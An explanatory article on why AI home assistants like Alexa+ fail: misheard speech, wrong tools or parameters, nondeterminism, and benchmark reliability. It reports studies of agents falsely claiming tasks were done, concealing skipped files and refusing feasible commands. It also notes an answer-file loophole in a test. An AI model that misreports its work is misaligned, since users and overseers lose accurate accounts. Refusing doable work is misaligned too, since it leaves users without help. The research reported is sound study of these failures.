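An assistant can understand a request, have permission to carry it out, and still do the wrong thing. "Play 'Take Five' by Dave Brubeck" is clear and harmless, so it needs no clarification. When Pogue made this request, Alexa+ played "'Round Midnight" by the Wes Montgomery Trio. After he objected, Alexa+ announced that "Take Five" was now playing, then played "Night Lights" by the Gerry Mulligan Sextet. On the third attempt, it announced "Take Five" again but played nothing for 23 seconds.

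Alexa+ took the wrong action and also gave a false success report, meaning it said a task was done when it was not.

### From the spoken request to the finished action

Speech recognition is the first step that can fail. In the same session, Pogue told Alexa+ that sewage was pouring out of his kitchen faucet. Alexa+ asked when he needed a plumber and displayed four answers, including "ASAP". He said "ASAP", and it replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq." He guesses that it heard "Hey Shaq" and asks why it wasn't listening only for the four answers on the screen.

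Speech recognisers can do something close to this. A classic recogniser looks for the words $w$ that best explain the audio $a$, weighing how well they fit the sound against how likely anyone is to say them:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w \; p(a \mid w)\, p(w)$$

Suppose "Hey Shaq" fits the sound three times as well as "ASAP", but "ASAP" is a hundred times as likely as an answer to the question. The recogniser should then choose "ASAP". If it has no information about the question, it can only weigh the sound against how common each phrase is in general. Allowing only the four answers would rule out "Hey Shaq" completely, but then Alexa+ couldn't understand "never mind, it's stopped".

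Even when given the right words, a model can choose the wrong tool or none. Amazon suggests telling Alexa+ that the pizza for cheese lovers is fresh out of the oven, so that it announces the news. When Pogue tried this, Alexa+ answered, "Sounds delicious." It apparently treated the sentence as small talk and never called the announcement tool. Forcing a model to use a tool doesn't solve this. When Meijer made a model use its calculator and asked for the capital of the USA, the model sent the calculator "2 + 3".

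An assistant can also use the right tool on the wrong device or person. If a user with two heaters says "turn off the heater I left on", the assistant needs to check which one is on. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), which tests whether agents can work out which device a user means, separately counts wrong choices made without reading the state of any device. Payments carry the same risk. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) uses the example of refunding a duplicate charge. The agent needs evidence that this particular charge is a duplicate, and another charge for the same amount is not enough. If two people in a family each pay $12.99 for the same streaming service, an agent could easily mistake one payment for a duplicate of the other, and the refund might even go through.

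An assistant can choose the right device but send it a command with a missing or wrong parameter. In one case from *SMH-Bench* (2026), a smart-home test by the appliance maker Midea and several universities, a user asked the model to start the water heater in a particular bathroom. The model found the heater and looked up the command, which required a mode, an amount of water and a temperature. The model supplied only the mode, so the simulated home rejected the command and the heater never started.

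A call with a wrong but valid value runs without producing an error, unlike a malformed call. In an example from *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was asked to lower a media player's volume by 3 from 28, and set it to 20 instead of 25. Small models that run inside the home make cruder mistakes. In *Trail* (2026), one sent a command to switch on a bedroom air conditioner that did not exist, and another set a light's brightness to 150 because the user had asked for an impossible level. Hewitt (2026), in *Speaking to the Edge*, built a "gatekeeper" of fixed rules that checks each command before it reaches a device. Such rules can stop the air conditioner and brightness commands, but like other checks on a command's form, they would accept the volume of 20.

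Even a correct call can fail if the assistant's information about the home or the user's accounts is outdated or wrong. The Alexa app listed Pogue's Sonos speaker as a smart light. After hours of troubleshooting, he found that his request for "Take Five" had failed because Alexa+ was treating his Spotify account as a free one, which doesn't allow requests for individual songs. Once he removed his Spotify details and added them again, Alexa+ could play the songs he asked for.

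### The error message that never came

The last step is the reply from the other software, in this case the music service. Since Alexa+ had Pogue listed as a free user, a refusal would have been reasonable, and he would have missed only one song. Pogue asks why it didn't just say that requesting songs requires a paid account. He would have known at once that it had his account type wrong and checked the account settings first.

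Without that message, everything he heard misled him about the cause. A wrong track suggests that the assistant misheard the title, and silence suggests a crash. When he asked whether it had crashed, Alexa+ said it was running fine and the song should be playing. Because the message was missing, he spent hours on a wrong setting that he could have fixed by reconnecting an account. The language model didn't get the message either, and that was the one fact it needed to suggest the fix.

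Alexa+ also failed when Pogue asked for a playlist of Broadway opening numbers. It told him it had created one, though it can make playlists only on Amazon Music, and then played the finale of *Company*.

The transcripts don't show where the error message was lost. The music service may have substituted another track and returned an ordinary confirmation, the software in between may have dropped the error, or the model may have received it and not reported it. In the first two cases a better model would not have helped much, because it would have received the same misleading text.

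Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, describes this problem formally. Suppose an assistant orders groceries and the shop's reply gets lost, so that the model receives only a timeout. The order may or may not have gone through, but what the model observes, $O$, is the same:

$$O(s_{\text{ordered}}) = O(s_{\text{not ordered}})$$

When an assistant orders dinner and gets no reply from the shop, it can't work out by reasoning alone whether the order was placed. Trying again may bring a second delivery, and stopping may leave the user without dinner. The shop's software has to either report whether the order went through or recognise a repeated request as the same order, so that retrying is harmless. In Wang's tests, which deliberately lost replies, protections of this kind cut duplicate actions by 57 percentage points.

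### Smart-home tests

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues at Apple, 2024) identified several of these difficulties by testing models with tools whose effects last, so that one call can depend on an earlier one. Three kinds of task were hard even for the best models of the time. In the first, a tool works only after another has changed something, as when a phone must leave flight mode before it can send a message. In the second, the model must convert the user's words into the form a tool accepts, such as "next Friday" into a date. In the third, the request lacks necessary information.

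Li and colleagues built 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices, and more than 170,000 commands for them. Many commands named a device or function that the home didn't have, which made all or part of the command impossible. A model passed only if it got every part of a command right, which included rejecting the impossible parts. With four worked examples to follow, o3-mini had the best overall score of the 13 models, 74 percent. It succeeded on 84 percent of valid commands for one device and 88 percent of impossible ones, but on only 38 percent of commands that mixed valid and impossible parts.

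The paper's most quoted result is that GPT-4o scored zero on commands for several devices in which every part was impossible. That score probably exaggerates the problem. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4o scored 55 out of 100 on the same commands, and when given four examples it passed 62 percent of them. It may have rejected the whole command once when the test required a separate rejection for each part.

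Li and colleagues also sorted GPT-4o's errors. In about 43 percent, the model overlooked information about the home, such as the fact that the storage room had no air purifier. In 34 percent, it broke the required format, in one case only by putting quotation marks around the name of a heating mode. In 28 percent, it refused something it could have done. For example, it refused to set a light to half brightness because the light was off. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the model can make several errors on one command.

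These models are now old, but SMH-Bench has more recent results. It has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. For tasks that change the home, software compares the home's state before and after, and fails the model if an unrelated device has changed. The table shows the success rates of three of the 13 models tested when they began with a basic list of rooms and devices and had to look up everything else.

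| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple command | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Commands for several devices or with conditions | 84.4% | 81.2% | 78.0% |
| Vague requests | 92.0% | 91.3% | 84.7% |
| Automations | 64.0% | 68.7% | 49.3% |
| Requests that depend on earlier turns | 88.5% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| Requests that depend on saved preferences | 86.0% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
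| Questions about the home | 88.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| All tasks | 85.2% | 84.1% | 79.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score in the test, but its score fell from 90.2 percent in small homes, which had five or six devices on average, to 78.6 percent in the largest home.

Automations were the weakest category for all three models. In one task, the user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever a sensor detected someone. The model identified the right kind of trigger, checked one sensor after another, and then asked for confirmation without having created anything. A mistake like this can do more harm than a lamp that doesn't respond, because the user may not notice it until they are on a dark staircase.

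Checking the devices helped the models with some tasks and hurt them with others. In a second version of the test, the models received a full summary of the home and had to answer in one go. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled only 61 percent of vague requests that way, compared with 91 percent when it could check the devices. But GPT-5.4 did better on automations with the summary, at 65 percent, perhaps because there were fewer steps where it could go wrong.

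Two kinds of error were most common when the models had to look things up. In the first, the required change to the home never happened, which accounted for 58 percent of GPT-5.4's errors and 31 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In the second, the model issued a command with a missing or empty parameter, which accounted for about 46 percent of Gemini's errors and 45 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but less than 5 percent of GPT-5.4's. The two overlap, since a heater that never starts because the command lacked a temperature also leaves the home unchanged. The breakdown has no category for choosing the wrong device. *PEC-Home* (2026), which tests commands that get shorter as a household repeats them, distinguishes between choosing the wrong room, setting the wrong parameter and ignoring what the user asked for earlier.

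### Why an assistant reports success without having it

Like the confirmation of the plumber reminder, "Now playing" is just a likely continuation of the text before it. If the music player returns an empty result, or confirms only that it received the command, nothing in the context window contradicts that sentence.

Del Rey (2025), in *Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, reports much the same trouble with music as Pogue. Unless he named the speaker in front of him, Alexa+ told him that Spotify was playing when it wasn't. He also asked it to talk more slowly so he could take notes. For several minutes, whenever he asked for a slower or faster voice, it said it had made the change but did the opposite.

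A misleading result can have the same effect as an empty one. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a fake confirmation from the test software and finished without checking the order status.

But agents also claim success when they already have evidence that they failed. *RUIBench* (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on controlling robots. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82 percent of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 71 percent. The researchers then gave a fresh model only the final images that the agents had already received. It recognised 70 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 81 percent of Codex's. The agents had made most of these claims without taking another look.

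Training may be partly responsible for false reports of success. *EnvOpt* (2026) compares two training runs in which a model had to deliver audio clips by an approved route. In both, the model first tried a route it had no permission to use, which the software rejected. In one run the model then admitted the error, while in the other it said it had delivered the clips. It later delivered them properly in both runs and earned the full reward, because the checking program looked only at the final state. Such training neither favours nor discourages the false statement.

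A rater who reads the conversation could reward a false report of success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) asked five language models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. The three judges examined most closely rated runs that ended in confident language as more complete than runs that ended in an honest admission, regardless of what had happened. If a judge like that supplied the reward in training, an agent would score higher by writing "all set" than by admitting failure. Neither paper compared models trained with and without such rewards, so this cause is plausible but not established.

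An agent may also report success simply to end a run. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found agents in simulated rooms that reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation, or reporting success may have been their default way of ending a run, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How often agents claim unfinished work is finished

Advani analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. In one failure, the agent told the customer that a $686 refund was on its way, but the airline's database had no record of it. False reports of success like this made up 45 to 48 percent of failures in the airline and shop tasks. The share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked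 instead of checks that it had.

These figures are shares of failed conversations. Most conversations succeeded, so false success occurred in only about 6 percent of all conversations. Advani found the cases by looking for phrases such as "has been processed" in the last message of failed conversations. People who checked a sample agreed with over 90 percent of the labels, but the method could still count it as false success when an agent cancelled the wrong flight and truthfully reported that it had cancelled a flight.

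Advani also looked at older agents, built on GPT-4o and other models of its time, that used simulated apps for email, calendars, payments, music and shopping. When these agents failed a task and recorded a verdict on their own work, the verdict was "success" 76 percent of the time. The rate was 95 percent for Spotify tasks and 65 percent for Amazon tasks. Advani suggests that a missing order is harder to hide than a failure in a task that mostly involves looking things up. The 76 percent figure excludes many runs that ended without a verdict.

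*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough test of recent models, examines unfinished work rather than failed actions. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software team's list of planned work, and to report how they had done so. All the files fitted in the context window, and all the tools worked. The researchers checked the record of tool calls to see which files each agent had opened, and they counted a file as opened if the agent had read even one line. The agents left files unopened in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. About 80 percent of those incomplete reviews were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unopened files.

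| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete | Incomplete reviews that left the gap unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 59.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% |
| All 12 models | 32.1% | 52.8% | 27.5% |

Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't report what it had skipped. Claude Opus 5 was the most likely to disclose a gap, but did so in only four out of ten incomplete reviews. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures are less certain because it refused three of the five tasks.

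Smyth and colleagues had hidden defects in the files, and agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. These were coding agents working on business documents and software, so the percentages don't transfer to a household, but the same situation can arise there. A parent who asks an assistant to go through sixty emails from the school and list the deadlines has no easy way to tell if it read only forty.

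Many false reports are partly true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classed 235 false claims, 69 percent of those it studied, as overstating what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". The request the user cared about was unchanged.

### Whether a separate check helps

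Some evidence that checking helps comes from Advani's phone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the phone's state. Only 3 percent of failures in those tasks were false reports of success. Phone support also differs from airlines and shops in other ways, so Advani treats the link between checking and fewer false reports as a hypothesis.

Wang tested this idea with software that sometimes told an agent that an action had succeeded when it had failed, or the reverse. The test compared agents with and without a tool for checking the actual state, keeping everything else the same. The check reduced wrong final claims by an average of 28 percentage points. The reduction was 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol because its reports were already cautious enough to avoid these mistakes. Yet in the file reviews, 95 percent of Sol's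 incomplete reports were misleading. A model that is careful about a doubtful tool result may be much less careful about work it has skipped. Because Wang provoked the errors on purpose, the 28-point reduction doesn't measure how many false reports a check would prevent in daily use.

Software that checks only whether each action worked can miss a failure of the whole task. An assistant asked to put seven items in a shopping cart might add six without an error and leave out the seventh. When the agents in *RUIBench* received a notice each time an action failed, the share of failed runs in which they claimed to have finished fell only from 87.5 to 81.2 percent. Automatic retries lowered it to 75 percent but didn't make the agents succeed more often.

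A second language model that reads the agent's account is a poor checker of false success. In the customer-service tasks, none of the models Advani used as judges scored above 0.65 at telling false success from real success, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with a full description of what the agent should have achieved. When each method could flag 10 percent of the conversations for a person to review, the best judge caught 13 percent of the false successes. A simple program that counted words and phrases caught 72 percent, although half of the conversations it flagged were false alarms.

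*StateAct* (2026) avoids the problem by hiding the agent's account from the checker. When the agent says it has finished, a separate checker receives only the user's original instruction and access to the computer. It looks for the result where the user wanted it, for example in the calendar's stored data, and ignores any evidence the agent left in its own files. If the result isn't there, the agent has up to three rounds to fix it.

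A checker also needs a way to report uncertainty. The one in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) can return true, false or unknown, because some systems take a while to show a change. It only reads the state, so repeating the check does no harm. A check that is too strict may still trigger a retry while the first order is going through, and an incomplete check may accept a half-finished task as complete.

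For "Take Five", the check would have to compare the title of the track playing with the title Pogue had asked for. Checking only whether music was playing would have caught the silence but missed both of the wrong songs.

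## Why the same request works one day and fails the next

When the podcaster podfeet asks Siri AI to create reminders while she's walking, it usually does, but sometimes it doesn't, and she couldn't find a pattern. Unlike a fixed routine, an assistant built on a language model can give a different result when a user repeats a request word for word, because several other things can change from day to day.

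### Random choice and rounding

The best-known source of variation is the random draw that picks each token. Developers control how much it matters with a setting called temperature, $T$. The model gives each possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If only two tokens are possible and they score 2 and 1, the first has a 73 percent chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and a 99 percent chance at 0.2. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score.

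That should make the output identical every time, but in practice it doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

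A server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, which can change the last digits of a token's score. One user's token scores therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the output builds on that choice.

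The lab sent an open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to a summary called *The Unseen Variable*. When the lab changed the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Repeatable output is therefore possible, but it is slower to generate. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for its own method and cites 61.5 percent for Thinking Machines Lab's. Reviewers already complain that household assistants are slow.

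### How a small difference grows

A different token may change only the phrasing of a reply, but in an agent it can change the next tool call, whose results change everything after it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 programming tasks, using three open-weight models. With one of the models at its usual temperature, half of the pairs of runs on the same task had diverged by the fifth token. Even at temperature zero, half had diverged by the 56th.

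In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

Turning the temperature down didn't make the overall scores steadier. It cut one model's success rate from 31.4 to 20.4 percent in one of the two agent programs, while a stronger model scored about the same either way.

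The timing of other software can matter too. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks, five times each, as it operated a computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. It succeeded in all five runs on 42 of the tasks. With a faster connection to the computer, the number fell to 40, a drop small enough to be chance. At that speed, though, a screenshot can arrive before the screen has finished updating. In one example, Astra opened a "Save As" window that appeared only in the second screenshot. A household assistant faces the same problem when it checks whether a garage door is open while the door is still moving.

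### Changes the user doesn't notice

Even when the user repeats a request word for word, the rest of the context window, such as saved memories or the list of devices, may have changed. "Turn off the lamp" may work on Monday and fail on Tuesday because someone has added a second lamp to the app.

People also seldom repeat a request exactly. One member of a family says "cancel my subscription" and another says "end my plan", and an assistant may handle only one of the requests correctly. To the family, the assistant seems to work for some people and not for others.

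Finally, the maker can replace the model, edit its instructions or change a tool without telling the user. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that test results apply only to the exact system tested, and that the affected parts need retesting after any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow. Likewise, three months of successful reminders are weaker evidence about tomorrow's reminder if the maker updated the assistant overnight. Updates also fix faults, as Google's November update to Gemini for Home did.

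Repeating the request straight away can help if the cause was a random draw or a slow device, but not if an update has broken the command.

### What a success rate means for a household

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure for jobs that an assistant has to get right every time. It is called pass^k, and it is the chance that an assistant succeeds at the same task in all of $k$ attempts. They ran each task $n$ times, counted the successes $c$, and worked out what share of all possible groups of $k$ runs contained only successes:

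$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, this comes to

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If attempts are independent, an assistant that succeeds 90 percent of the time would get through eight attempts without a failure only 43 percent of the time ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$).

The same arithmetic applies to a household that gives ten commands a day.

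| Success rate per command | Average time between failures | Chance of a day without a failure | Chance of a week without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 day | 35% | less than 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 days | 82% | 24% |
| 99% | 10 days | 90% | 49% |
| 99.9% | 100 days | 99% | 93% |

A score of 98 percent would look excellent in most of the tests described so far, but at that rate this household would see a failure about every five days. Whether that is acceptable depends on the command. A lamp that fails to turn on once every five days is a nuisance, but few people would rely on a morning alarm that failed as often.

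### Why the attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every task is equally hard, but some tasks almost always work and others almost never do. Suppose an assistant always succeeds at half of a household's commands and succeeds at the other half 80 percent of the time. Its average success rate is 90 percent, for which the formula gives a pass^8 of 43 percent, but its actual pass^8 is 58 percent.

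Real agents differ from the formula by much more than that. The table compares the formula with actual results over five attempts at each task.

| Agent and tasks | Average success rate | All five succeed, by the formula | All five succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, programming (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 34.4% | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, programming (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 63.5% | 10% | 49.1% |
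| GPT-6 Astra, computer use (Aggarwal and colleagues) | 87.2% | 50% | 84% |

Astra failed six of the 50 tasks in all five runs, and only two tasks gave mixed results. This consistency helps a user who repeats the same few commands every day, because she can learn which ones to avoid. But it also means that trying again helps less than it would if each attempt were independent. With independent attempts, DeepSWE-preview would have solved 88 percent of the tasks at least once in five tries, but it solved 52.9 percent.

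Other agents are inconsistent on more tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), an agent working on simulated websites completed 65.4 percent of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 43.3 percent all three times. So more than a fifth of the tasks worked on some attempts and failed on others.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, found that results varied most between runs in tasks involving several applications and least in simple tasks that need only one. On a task about expense claims, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Two runs can diverge at each decision, so booking a dinner through a calendar, a messaging app and a restaurant's website is likely to vary more than setting a timer.

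Failures also cluster in time. Several of Pogue's music requests to Alexa+ failed because of one wrong account setting, and an outage or a bad update can break many commands on the same day. With a 98 percent success rate, a household might have a perfect month and then six failures in one evening. The average of one failure every five days still holds when failures cluster, but the chances of a clean day or week in the household table assume that failures are independent.

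Using a second model as a check has a similar problem. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates how often both will fail.

### The Princeton reliability study

Success rates alone are little help in predicting how an assistant will behave from day to day, so Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately, dividing it into four dimensions.

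| Dimension | Question | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Ran every task five times and compared the results, the steps and the cost |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change a little? | Reworded each task five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it has probably failed? | Asked it afterwards how confident it was, from 0 to 100 |
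| Safety | Does it break rules, and how much harm follows? | Had GPT-4o read the record of each run and rate any violations |

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 from the airline part of τ-bench. The GAIA tasks involve searching the web, reading files and combining the information. In the airline tasks, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. The other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks were excluded because another team had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

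The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so products that use a higher temperature may be less consistent than these results suggest. In the robustness test, each tool call had a 20 percent chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, and agents could often recover by retrying.

The main measure of consistency compares only results. For each task, let $p$ be the share of the five runs that succeeded. The task's score is

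$$(2p - 1)^2$$

and outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all the tasks.

A task that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 80 percent of the time scores 0.36. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its result never changes. The measure is therefore useful only alongside accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in this formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. An agent that succeeded at a task four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded about half the time. The final version, published at ICML in 2026, corrects this, so outcome-consistency figures quoted from the preprint are too low. The researchers also closed several loopholes in the GAIA test, including a file containing the right answer that agents could open.

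### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. In late November 2026 it still listed the same 15 agents, so it had no scores for GPT-6 Astra or the newer Claude models.

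Part of the gap between the accuracy and reliability trends comes from their different scales. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, and the overall reliability score ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the worst agent has a fairly high reliability score, which leaves little room for improvement. The lack of progress on GAIA between one model and its successor is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on comparing two different scales.

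On the corrected measure, outcome consistency looks better than the paper's description of it as "low" suggests. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87, and the other eleven between 0.55 and 0.80. The most accurate agent scores 0.85, which still means that between 16 and 23 percent of its tasks had mixed results over five runs, a lot for anyone who wants to rely on it.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The tracker's figures suggest that the smaller models' advantage may lie more in repeating the same steps than in getting the same result. One agent with an accuracy of 27.6 percent scores 0.75 for taking its steps in the same order, compared with 0.63 for the most accurate agent. For getting the same outcome, it scores 0.69 and the most accurate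 agent scores 0.85. Most users don't care about the order of the steps as long as the task gets done. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a spreadsheet task that Astra completed correctly five times, taking anywhere from two to seven rounds of actions.

### Sensitivity to rewording

Agents coped well when tools failed, but many did worse when the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task in the way people really type, with abbreviations, typos and missing words. For example, a question about the latest census figure for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".

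The score for this is the accuracy on reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. The four most accurate agents score between 0.84 and 0.90, so they lost 10 to 16 percent of their successes when the tasks were reworded. The newest models did somewhat better than older ones. The losses were larger on GAIA, perhaps because an agent that misreads an open question can start the wrong search, while an airline agent has only a few actions to choose from.

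Some of this loss may come from a few rewordings that left out something the agent needed. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep every detail, but they describe filtering only for formatting and very short texts. Even so, the result fits the experience of families who find that one phrasing works and another doesn't. For important commands, it is sensible to reuse wording that worked before or to save the command as a fixed routine.

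### Whether an assistant can tell that it failed

An assistant's failures are easier to tolerate if it warns the user about them. This takes two separate abilities. The first is calibration, which means that the assistant's stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, it succeeds in 80 percent of the cases where it states 80 percent confidence. The second is discrimination, which means that its confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. An assistant that succeeds 70 percent of the time and always states 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which bookings to check.

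Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude, although most models were still badly overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination has improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Discrimination scores on the tracker range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. The most accurate agent scored lowest, at 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes.

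The safety results are more encouraging. The newest models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks, and most violations were minor. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The violation rates are less certain than the success rates because GPT-4o judged the violations, while the researchers checked success against known answers.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

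While assistants remain imperfect, two models with the same accuracy can behave very differently. One may fail at a fixed set of tasks, which its developers can find and fix, while the other fails at different tasks each day. One objection to studying reliability separately is that a capable enough assistant will also be reliable, since an assistant that always succeeds is consistent and can be fully confident every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect assistant, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

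Newer evidence strengthens the objection, at least for consistency. Astra's results over five runs would give it an outcome consistency of about 0.97 on the Princeton formula, well above any agent on the tracker. Among the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the stronger Devstral-2 was also more consistent. Capability and consistency seem to rise together once a model can do most of the tasks in a test.

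But Astra got the same wording every time, and its tasks took about a minute and a half on average. On a harder set of computer tasks, where a run took about 15 minutes, its score fell from 90.8 to 68.2 percent at the same setting. Aggarwal and colleagues don't report repeated runs for those tasks, so we can't tell from their data whether its failures there are equally predictable. More capable models also haven't reliably become better at recognising their own failures. The objection may well be right about timers and lamps, but it is much less convincing for jobs with many steps.

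### From airline desks to kitchens

The airline tasks have a lot in common with household ones, since the agent has to get details from a person, follow rules and take actions that are hard to undo. The simulated customer is also a language model, and it phrases things differently in every run. This is realistic, but it means some of the inconsistency comes from the customer. GAIA is further from home life, with tasks more like "find a plumber who is open on Sunday" than "set a timer for ten minutes".

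A typical household command is shorter than the tasks in either test, so assistants probably handle it more consistently. But neither test includes speech recognition, a weak wireless signal or a speaker who changes their mind mid-sentence. Nobody appears to have published pass^k results for Alexa+, Siri AI or Gemini for Home.

The tests are also too small to measure the success rates that matter at home. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts. If an assistant succeeded in all of them, and the attempts were independent, its true failure rate could be as high as 2.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For a household that gives ten commands a day, a perfect score therefore wouldn't distinguish an assistant that fails about once every five days from one that fails about once every hundred. Showing a success rate of 99.9 percent would take about 3,000 successful attempts in a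 row, or ten months of that household's commands, and the maker would have to leave the assistant unchanged during that time.

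## How these failures differ from those of narrow automation

Narrow automation is software that carries out a fixed set of commands or rules, such as a thermostat schedule, a household routine or an older voice assistant. A thermostat schedule will do next Monday what it did last Monday, so predicting its behavior doesn't require repeated trials. Narrow automation also fails, sometimes badly, but its failures follow a different pattern from those of AI assistants.

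### From a spoken phrase to fixed code

An older voice assistant turns speech into text, matches the text to one command in a fixed set, fills in the command's blanks and runs code that a programmer wrote for it. Developers call the command an intent and the blanks slots. Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling a home, still has a built-in assistant of this kind, called Assist. An invented template for switching on lights might look like this:

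`(turn|switch|put) on [the] {room} (light|lights|lamp)`

The round brackets hold alternatives, the square brackets an optional word and the curly brackets a blank. In a home with eight rooms, the template accepts 3 × 2 × 8 × 3 = 144 sentences and no others. "Turn on the kitchen light" is one of them. The match produces the intent "turn on" and the slot "kitchen". The code then looks up the light in that room and switches it on.

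Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, calls the older assistants "template matchers" in Tuohy's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), an article for The Verge. They find a keyword such as "play" and then expect one to three more words. The commercial products were a little more flexible than this suggests, because Amazon and Google trained statistical models on example phrases, which let their assistants accept some wordings that nobody had listed. Their speech recognisers also worked with probabilities. But once the software had chosen a command, fixed code carried it out.

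A routine can run without a spoken request. It has a trigger, often a condition, and an action. For example, if the hall sensor detects movement and it is after sunset, the routine turns on the hall light. A thermostat schedule is a routine whose trigger is the time of day.

### One command and one request, in both kinds of system

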